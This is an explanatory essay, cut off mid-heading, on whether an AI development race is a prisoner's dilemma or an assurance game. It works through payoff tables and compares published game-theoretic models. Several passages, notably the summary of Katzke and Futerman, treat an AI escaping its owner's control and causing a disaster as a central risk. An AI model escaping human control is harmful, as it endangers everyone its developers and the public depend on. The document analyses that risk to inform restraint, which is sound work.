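# Prisoner's Dilemma or Assurance Game? How to Model an AI Race and How to Change It

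## The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states build more capable AI as fast as they can, partly because each fears what will happen if another gets there first. Many of the people running the race would like it to slow, but it is easier for a company to agree that everyone should slow down than to do so alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Connor Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day.

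The claim that no developer can slow down alone fits two games equally well in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who make the claim usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. The other game is the assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. The games differ in whether a player would rather race or hold back when its rival holds back. People in the debate often leave out this preference, although the two games call for different remedies.

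### Prisoners and hunters

Two suspects sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor who can prove only a minor offence makes each of them the same offer. In the version in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (McAdams 2008), a suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves five years. If both confess, each serves three years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. Confessing reduces a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, from one year to none if the other stays silent and from five years to three if the other confesses. So both confess and serve three years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

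In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation, tested a game with this structure by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

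The assurance game, which game theorists also call the stag hunt, is based on a story two centuries older than the prisoner's dilemma. In the *Discourse on Inequality*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a party hunting a deer, in which everyone has to stay at his post. He had no doubt that if a hare ran past one of the men, the man would chase it. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) assigned payoffs to a version with two hunters. A share of the deer is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for the deer alone is worth 0. A hunter does better by staying if he expects his partner to stay (4 against 3), and by leaving if he expects his partner to leave (3 against 0). Neither can gain by cheating the other, since each wants the shared deer most, but the hunt can still fail if one doubts that the other will stay.

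### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

In an AI race the two moves are restraint, meaning pausing or slowing to an agreed pace, and racing, meaning developing as fast as possible. Two players with two moves each produce four outcomes, and four letters name what one player gets from them:

- R, the reward, is the payoff from mutual restraint.
- S, the sucker's payoff, comes from restraint against a rival who races.
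- T, the temptation, comes from racing against a rival who holds back.
- P, the punishment, is the payoff from mutual racing.

The tables below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell gives the row player's payoff first, then the rival's.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Assurance game:

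| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best reply is the move with the highest payoff given what the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best reply to both restraint (4 beats 3) and racing (2 beats 1). Racing therefore strictly dominates restraint, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, neither move dominates, because the best reply to restraint is restraint (4 beats 3) and the best reply to racing is racing (2 beats 1).

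A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing their own move alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual racing, even though both players prefer mutual restraint. The assurance game has two, mutual restraint and mutual racing.

The prisoner's dilemma has the payoff ordering T > R > P > S. The assurance game requires R > T, P > S and R > P, but T can be higher than, lower than or equal to P. In Skyrms's version T and P are equal, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. The games in the tables above differ only in that the values of R and T are swapped.

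*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) calls the two motives for racing "greed" and "fear". Greed is T − R, the gain from racing against someone who holds back. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by racing against someone who races. A prisoner's dilemma contains both motives, while an assurance game contains only fear.

Three other games come up in arguments about races. In Deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither wants an agreement to hold back. In Harmony, each side does best by holding back, whatever the other does, so no agreement is necessary. In Chicken, the ordering is T > R > S > P, so each side wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races.

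Analysts should consider Deadlock more often than they usually do. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advised students of international politics who observe a conflict to consider first whether the parties have any common interest, before asking why they failed to realise it. It is easy to skip this step with AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the players choose between safe and unsafe development, and the payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. That is Deadlock, since two unsafe developers do better in the round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, however, unsafe developers run a growing risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once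 the risk passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety is worth more, so the players have a common interest in it.

### Why the label matters

Imagine that inspectors could prove beyond doubt that a rival had slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma this does not help. A player who learns that the rival is holding back learns that racing will now pay 4 instead of 2, and races. For restraint to pay, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty that lowers T below R, or else an authority has to enforce an agreement that both sides would otherwise break. (Repeated play can do some of this work, because a rival can answer racing today with racing tomorrow.)

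In an assurance game, the same inspectors would be enough without any punishment. Each side already wants to match the other's restraint and needs only good reason to believe that restraint is real.

The assurance game can still end in a race. If each side expects the other to race, both race, and both expectations prove correct. Neither can escape alone, since holding back against a racer gives the worst payoff in the table. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, listed reasons why one hunter might distrust another who wants the stag as much as he does. The other might not understand the situation, might lose control of himself when a rabbit appears, or might suspect some third hunter of being unreliable. A hunter who voices any of these worries makes the rest more likely to leave, which makes leaving more sensible for him too. How confident a hunter must be in the others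 to stay depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. With Skyrms's numbers, a hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to leave as to stay should take the hare.

The games also differ in what a player has to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, each prisoner needs to know only his own payoffs to see that he should confess, because confessing is better for him whatever the other does. In an assurance game, the right move depends on what the rival will do, which depends in part on what the rival expects. Intelligence about a rival's intentions can therefore settle the choice in an assurance game, but it doesn't help a player choose a move in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

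### Where the distinction came from

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, a paper on how much a society should save, the economist Amartya Sen (1967) distinguished an "isolation paradox", which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, from an "assurance problem". Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, reduces the difference to which choice is better for the last person when everyone else cooperates. That person does better by defecting in the isolation paradox, but by cooperating in the assurance problem. Sen's version of the assurance problem is demanding because a player gains by cooperating only if every other player cooperates. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traced the name "assurance game" to Sen's paper.

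Jervis brought the stag hunt into the study of arms races. He was studying the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He ranked a state's outcomes in the same order as a hunter's: mutual disarmament first, being armed while others are disarmed second, an arms race with a high risk of war third, and being disarmed while others are armed last. States with those preferences can end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. According to Jervis, the prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in that players have offensive as well as defensive motives for defecting.

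In a footnote, Jervis describes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The writer compared the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. He never considered the case in which neither built, an omission that Jervis said strongly biased the analysis. In the letters used here, the memorandum covered T, S and P but left out R, without which nobody can tell whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or Deadlock.

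By the 1980s the prisoner's dilemma had become the standard model of failed cooperation. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, called it a "mistaken tendency" to treat that game as the one problem of collective action. His alternative was the coordination game, in which the difficulty is settling on one of several possible agreements. The tendency persisted, and McAdams later counted more than 3,000 law-review publications that mention the prisoner's dilemma. McAdams thought legal scholars liked the game for two reasons, neither of which shows that a given situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The game has a single equilibrium, so it gives a clear prediction, and every player gains from a sanction that forces cooperation, so it makes an unusually strong case for a law.

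Skyrms turned the comparison into a question about trust. To move from hunting hare to hunting stag, the hunters have to change what they believe about each other. He observed that the standard theory of rational choice identifies the best move for given beliefs but doesn't explain how those beliefs change. The practical difficulty in slowing an AI race that really is an assurance game is therefore how to change what the competitors believe about each other.

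### A prisoner's dilemma in which the firms want assurance

Writers on AI have kept the habit that Snidal complained of. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on games, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. This may work as a rule of thumb, but applying it to a particular race assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma without showing that it is.

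Martin's commentary is a clear example of using the prisoner's dilemma label without enough evidence. Martin wrote that the companies seem to see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage of that fact". Taken strictly, this means that each company would rather race than be the only one holding back (P > S), which is true in both games. The mention of assurance suggests the assurance game, because a company that does better by racing whatever the other does has no use for assurance when deciding whether to slow down.

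This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a company with a prisoner's dilemma's preferences also gains when its rival slows, so it has reason to call for mutual restraint, promise its own, and then race. The worry that the other company would "take advantage" is a belief about that company's preferences. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if both companies are right about each other, and an assurance game if both are wrong.

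Each company's ranking of R against T would settle which game they are in. Suppose OpenAI had slowed to an agreed pace, and Anthropic could verify this and knew that OpenAI could not quickly or secretly speed up again. Would Anthropic rather match that pace or pull ahead? The same question applies to OpenAI if Anthropic slows first. If both would match, and both also prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, they are in an assurance game. If both would pull ahead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they say they want assurance. One *GT-HarmBench* scenario does specify this ranking. A defence minister negotiating over autonomous weapons states that the best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to a limit, which justifies the label "prisoner's dilemma" in that case.

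Martin did offer some evidence about the ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the calls for a slowdown. If investors punish only a company that slows down alone, they lower S but don't change how R compares with T. If they punish slower growth even when every company slows, they lower R. A large enough fall in R turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and a larger one turns it into Deadlock. The drop in prices followed calls for a joint slowdown, which points towards a lower R, but a week of trading in other companies' shares is weak evidence about what Anthropic or OpenAI would do.

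The payoff ranking can also be disputed after someone has written it down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out the case for racing as a matrix in which racing dominates, then disputes the payoffs on the grounds that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race.

The two companies may also have different preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a game in which racing dominates for one player but not for the other. The second player would match restraint, but it knows its rival's preferences, expects the rival to race, and so races too. Both end up with P, although both prefer R, and the willing company cannot change this result by giving assurances.

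## Deciding who the players are and what they choose

A two-player, two-move table leaves out most of an AI race. There are more than two developers, governments can overrule them, and a company can slow down a little instead of stopping. Every model simplifies, but some simplifications determine which game the model produces before anyone has estimated a payoff.

### Companies, states, or companies inside states

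Companies are the obvious players, because they decide how much to spend on new capabilities and how much on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) models companies this way. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish firms that sell dangerous products. The paper argues that these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a system is, so competition can push companies to take less care than they would like.

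They also listed five conditions that make cooperation easier. Four describe payoffs: a large shared gain from cooperating (a high R), a small loss for a company that cooperates alone (an S that is not too low), a small gain from exploiting others' cooperation (a low T), and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (a low P). The fifth is trust. In a game played once, trust helps only if the payoffs are already those of an assurance game.

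The case for modelling states is that a government can order every company in its territory to slow down, which no company can do to its rivals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant work. They use two states because they think few states could assemble the computing power and talent. They concede that a state isn't a single decision-maker, since a governing party facing an election may act against the country's long-term interest.

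Leaving out either level can change the result. Suppose two American labs would each match the other's restraint. If they hold back while a Chinese lab keeps racing, much of the danger they hoped to avoid remains, and both fall behind. This lowers R, the value to them of mutual restraint, and if R drops below T, they are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models only the labs of one country. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. But foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, would also get the findings. A policy that looks ideal in a model of companies could therefore speed up a race between states.

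### How many players

Counting companies instead of states usually raises the number of players, and the effect of adding players differs between models. Many later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In that model, each team has some capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster for everyone.

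If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the disaster probability is

d = 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). When μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

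The effect can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formula for that case gives 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams cut safety in this version, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level. They find that when the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains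 that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer only if the number of firms is below the critical number.

A year earlier, one of the three had reached the opposite result. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make a player more competitive, but catastrophe follows if the loosest player crosses an unknown threshold. The risk is highest with two players, provided that nobody values winning more than survival. In an example where the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and small advantages are highly decisive, the lowest risk that players can sustain is about 42 per cent with two players and 32 per cent with five. The risk falls because a small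 loosening is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as fatal to a player however many others it kills.

Gan's results are closer to those of the 2026 paper. In an illustrative calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that adding a lab divides the industry's danger into smaller shares, so each lab takes less of it into account. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, each may put less into research as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous therefore depends on the model, and anyone relying on it should check which of these assumptions fits.

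### A pause, a level of safety, or a speed

Roussel and colleagues give each state two moves, a full pause or a race in which the winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. They think governments really do decide this way. Askell and colleagues also treat responsible development as all or nothing, but only for convenience, and they accept that it comes in degrees. Many company decisions, such as how long to test a model, are also matters of degree.

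Roussel and colleagues found a "Trust" world, an assurance game that Armstrong and colleagues had not found. Roussel's team had replaced a scale of safety levels with two moves and had let a disaster be much worse than losing. Their formulas show that the first change alone can be enough to produce the Trust world.

Suppose two equally capable states each value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0.7 and a disaster at 0, and uncertainty about the technology is at the lower of the paper's two settings. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.85 and racing 0.82. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.67 and racing 0.72. Each state does best by matching its rival, so this is an assurance game, and a mutual pause is stable.

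The result changes if each state can choose any level of safety and everything else stays the same. Against a fully safe rival, accepting a 5 per cent risk is worth 0.856, slightly more than the 0.85 from full safety. Each state therefore gains by cutting safety little by little, and two identical states settle only at a 33 per cent risk of disaster. With only two moves, the pause was stable because the only possible violation was a large one that left the violator worse off. A modeller should use two moves only if small violations are impossible or if others would notice them and treat them as large ones.

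Players who choose from a scale of options can still face an assurance problem. In Polborn's model, maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, because a player who is more careful than the most reckless rival gives up strength without making anyone safer. More restrained equilibria can also exist, unless a technical lead is so decisive that the reckless equilibrium is the only one.

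Companies can also choose a speed, which in Gan's model is the share of computing power that goes to capability research. A company can increase its safety effort without slowing down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Signing and complying looks like restraint in a model where companies choose only their safety effort. In Gan's model, if every lab raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power but can still choose its speed, labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

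### A disaster for everyone, or only for the reckless

If a disaster would ruin only the developer that caused it, the danger lowers T and P, and a player can escape it by holding back. If the danger is large enough, restraint is the best reply to whatever the rival does, and the game is Harmony. A disaster that would ruin everyone also lowers S, because holding back does not protect a player from a rival's mistake. Racing can therefore remain the best reply to a racing rival, however terrible the disaster would be. But racing against a restrained rival creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so a severe shared disaster tends to produce an assurance game.

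*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a catastrophe that strikes all players deters nobody, because it cancels out of their calculations. That reasoning fits a player who expects the rival to build the technology anyway, but not one who expects the rival to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers both cases with a model of two firms in which the shared risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. When that risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

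*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an influential early model in which a disaster harms only the developer who causes it. Developers earn a small benefit in every round and a large prize for finishing first. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of precautions and work s times as fast, but with probability p they lose everything they have earned. Developers copy strategies that do well instead of calculating a best reply.

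In a short race, where the prize is much larger than the income from each round, if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, everyone does better when all developers are safe. But safe behaviour spreads only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone.

That zone contains two different games. Setting the payoff of two safe developers to 1 gives, for a short race:

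R = 1, S = 0, T = 2s(1 − p), P = s(1 − p).

When s is 1.5, T exceeds R until p reaches 67 per cent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to that point. From 67 to 78 per cent it is an assurance game, but racing is still the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to race or not. A regulator who treated the whole zone as one problem would miss that assurance might be enough at the upper end.

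The length of the race matters just as much. With a 60 per cent risk, the short race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a race so long that the final prize hardly counts, the paper's figures for income and costs, with a 10 per cent chance of detection in each round, give R = 1, T = 0.86, S = 0.84 and P = 0.79. These payoffs make the game Harmony, which has no dilemma. It is uncertain which kind of race describes AI. In 2019, Askell and colleagues thought the case for a definite finish line was speculative, and that companies might be in a perpetual race to stay ahead.

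Han and colleagues report that sharing the setback among the developers doesn't change their results for short races. This is limited reassurance, because their setback takes away only winnings, and a safe developer who has lost a short race has almost none to lose. A catastrophe that kills people takes much more from the loser. The same caution applies to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses its game, because in both a disaster wipes out only the unsafe company's earnings.

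### Equal rivals, or a leader and followers

Equal rivals make a model simpler, and they suit a race in which the lead keeps changing hands. But a leader and a follower can want different things even if they fear disaster equally. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, let a disaster cost twice what a safe win is worth, and let the loser of a safe race get nothing. Their formulas then give three different games as the lead grows:

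| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same move | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal rivals) | Matches the rival | Matches the rival | Assurance game |
| 73% | Matches the rival | Races regardless | Both race |
| 88% | Pauses regardless | Races regardless | Only the follower races |

A follower that pauses along with the leader will probably lose, so it has more to gain from cutting corners. The leader will probably win anyway, so its own carelessness is the main source of danger. In the middle row, the leader's promises have no effect.

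Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to place in such a table. A trailing company that releases its weights can help other followers catch up. When all teams know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety, so a shrinking lead can make the leader less careful. Gan's finding that openness slows a race doesn't apply here, because it requires every lab to publish immediately, and this leader keeps its research private. The trailing company also can't withdraw weights that others have copied, so it may have no way to return to restraint. A modeller can treat the company as a player if it would respond to what the leader does, and otherwise as an outside factor that shrinks the lead.

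### What to write down before the payoffs

- Who decides, who can overrule them, and who could keep racing outside any agreement.
- What counts as restraint, whether small violations are possible, and what else each player could offer or threaten.
- Whose actions cause the disaster, who suffers it, and whether it takes more than the winnings.
- Who leads, by how much, and who knows it.
- Whether the race has a finish line, and how near it is.

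A set-up is unreliable if adding one player or one move reverses its conclusion. In Gan's model, adding labs can do this. When one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize for leading is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. If the prize is worth three times what each lab has without it, the rival slows when there are two labs, nobody reacts when there are three, and the rivals speed up when there are four, unless they are already at their limit.

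*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also shows that a model's results depend on the moves it allows. In its model, a leading state can share other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology, and this exchange can sometimes avert a race without outside enforcement. A model that allows only restraint and racing cannot include that agreement, whatever the payoffs.

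## Filling in the payoffs: how the risk of disaster decides the game

After choosing the players and their moves, a modeller has to decide how good or bad each outcome would be. People who think a slowdown is impossible usually focus on the payoff for racing while the rival holds back (T). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this temptation would wreck any treaty, because the side that broke out first could gain a decisive lead. In 2026 Hunter Ash argued on social media that the history of nuclear weapons is no reason for optimism. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but in Ash's view building a superintelligence and firing it are the same act, and the loser could not retaliate. Ash concluded that fear of disaster would hold countries back only if they put its probability "well north of 50%".

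*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, answers both with a short calculation. The race is a prisoner's dilemma while the risk of disaster is low, and it becomes an assurance game once the risk passes a threshold, which can be far below 50 per cent.

### The switch point

Two sides each choose whether to pause or to race to superintelligence. If both pause, nothing changes, and each gets 0. Four quantities describe everything else:

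- W is the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control.
- L is the value of losing to a rival whose AI stays under control. It is normally negative.
- −D is the value of a disaster, which is the same for both sides.
- d is the probability that the winner loses control of its AI and causes the disaster.

The model assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI matters. A side that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. The payoffs are then:

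R = 0

T = (1 − d)W − dD

S = (1 − d)L − dD

P = (1 − d)(W + L)/2 − dD

The post also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −W), because the winner takes from the loser whatever it gains. P then shrinks to −dD. This is below 0 whenever there is any risk, so both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. P is also higher than S unless disaster is certain, so racing is the best reply to racing. Both of these facts hold in the prisoner's dilemma and in the assurance game. What remains is whether T is higher than R, and it is higher only if (1 − d)W is greater than dD, which means

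d < W/(W + D).

Suppose that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9. The switch comes at d = 0.10. With a 5 per cent risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| d = 0.05 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| **Race** | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

With a 20 per cent risk, it is an assurance game:

| d = 0.20 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
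|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| **Race** | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

Every outcome except mutual restraint is worse in the second table, which makes restraint stable. At a 5 per cent risk of disaster, a side that cheats on a restrained rival gains half a point. At 20 per cent it loses a whole point, even though it is sure to win the race.

Only the ratio of D to W affects the switch point. Ash's 50 per cent is correct if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the switch point is 1 per cent.

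### What the fear of losing does

Separating the two motives for racing, greed and fear, shows what the model can and cannot explain. Greed is

T − R = (1 − d)W − dD.

Fear is

P − S = (1 − d)(W − L)/2.

L does not appear in the formula for greed, so the harm of coming second, however great, cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But that harm, which Aschenbrenner and Ash both stress, does make restraint riskier for a side that is unsure of its rival.

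D cancels out of the formula for fear, which is why *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a pessimistic conclusion. Its model starts after the race has begun, so it covers only the right-hand column of the tables, but the size of the disaster matters most in the left-hand column.

The post also answers Ash's point about nuclear weapons by separating two games. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma. Weapons cost 1 and a side that gets them first takes 2 from its rival, so T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2. Firing them is an assurance game. A first strike weakens the enemy's reply but can't prevent it, and the payoffs are R = 0, T = −2, P = −4 and S = −5. Racing to superintelligence has the same ordering as the firing game when d is high enough. Ash is right that the loser could not retaliate, but the deterrent in this model is the chance that the racer will lose control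 of its own AI.

### Earlier doubts about the arms race

The post credits Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, with making the point earlier. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compared three races with the same stakes. In an ordinary arms race, a side loses one unit by building weapons and takes ten from the other if it builds alone. T is 9, R is 0, P is −1 and S is −10, so both sides build. In what Grace called a "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody who understands the game would build. The third race falls between these, with a 50 per cent chance of destruction. There T is −1, P is −6 and S is −10, so each side wants to do whatever the other does.

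With Grace's numbers, the arms race becomes an assurance game at a risk of 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent, holding back is best whatever the rival does. The switch requires such a high risk because destruction is counted as no worse for a side than conquest, a loss of ten units in either case. Grace said that the numbers were invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. The exercise was meant to show that nobody can assume that a situation is an arms race without filling in the payoffs.

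The companies are plainly racing, but *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that this doesn't show racing is in their interests. Several cities might haul wooden horses through their gates as fast as possible, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Their hurry is no evidence of what is inside. Racing also doesn't show which game the companies are playing, because two suspicious players in an assurance game race just as hard as two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

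### Why published models disagree

Three other studies assign payoffs to a race between states, and they seem at first to contradict each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. They assume, as advocates of racing usually do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and value their survival above everything else.

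If both are true, they argue, racing is dangerous for the racer in three ways. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres before it was finished. They would hold back only if they did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. An AI able to overpower every army would be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control, and its abilities would have to grow so suddenly that there would be little time to learn how to control it. Even an obedient AI would give the few people in charge of it decisive power over their own country, which could end democracy there.

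Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that a state only wants to survive. Such a state gains little from victory that mutual restraint would not already give it, so W is close to zero and T falls below R at almost any risk. They therefore don't need to estimate how likely a loss of control is. Their argument doesn't cover a state that wants to dominate others, because W may be large for that state.

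Their own example also shows how easily such a state could end up racing. It supposes that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. It counts both outcomes as equally bad. The United States then builds, although it would have held back if it had been sure that China would too. (The payoff table in the paper has a slip. Read in the usual way, it gives 2 to a state that holds back against a racer and 1 to a state that races against one, which would make the game Harmony. The text makes clear that racing is meant to be the better reply.)

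Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for Rand, find both games despite the title. Their model has two countries, each developing AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to get there. The first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x of coming first, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The payoffs are:

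R = (A + B)/2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

P = (A + B)/2 − c

Accelerating against a baseline rival pays only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If so, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is greater, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, here an assurance game. Suppose that A is 3 and B is 1. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent, the switch comes at c = 0.5. If it raises the chance only to 60 per cent, a cost of 0.2 is enough. The temptation therefore depends on how much speed a country gains by cutting safety, as well as on the size of the prize. (They also model a repeated version, in which returns earned before AGI arrives matter too.)

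Roussel and colleagues fix the risk from a racing winner at 15 per cent and ask how bad the disaster has to be. They measure its cost, C, in units of a safe win. In the harshest case they consider, the loser gets nothing and capability largely decides who wins. Their formulas then give these results for two equal rivals:

- If C is below 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each matches the other, and the game is an assurance game.
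- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The first threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the winner's payoff. Doubling the technological uncertainty has almost the same effect. A lead can remove the assurance game. If the leader would win 80 per cent of the time when both make the same move, it pauses whatever the follower does once C passes 2.9. The follower is willing to match a pause once C reaches 3.1, so above that level both pause without needing assurance.

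Roussel and colleagues get a third result, Harmony, because their "pause" does not stop development of the technology. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins there is no disaster. Pausing therefore gives some protection even when the rival races. In the LessWrong post, a side that holds back has no chance of winning, so holding back does not give this protection.

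| Model | If both hold back | If one races alone | Assurance game if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds superintelligence | It wins for certain, with risk d | d is above W/(W + D) |
| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | It risks war, loss of control and tyranny at home | States value survival above all |
| Abraham and colleagues | AGI arrives with less danger | It is likelier to come first, and both pay c | c is above (0.5 − x)(A − B) |
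| Roussel and colleagues | One side wins safely | It is likelier to win, with a 15% risk if it does | C is between 1.6 and 8.9 (equal rivals, harshest case) |

The remaining differences are smaller than they look. At a 15 per cent risk, the post's formula requires a disaster 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues' figure of 1.6 becomes 4.2 when converted to the same scale, where a safe win is 1, a safe loss is −1 and mutual restraint is 0. Their figure is still lower because a lone racer in their model wins only 82 per cent of the time, so cheating is worth less. Neither number measures how bad a disaster would be or how much a government wants to win.

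### If the prize is as large as the loss

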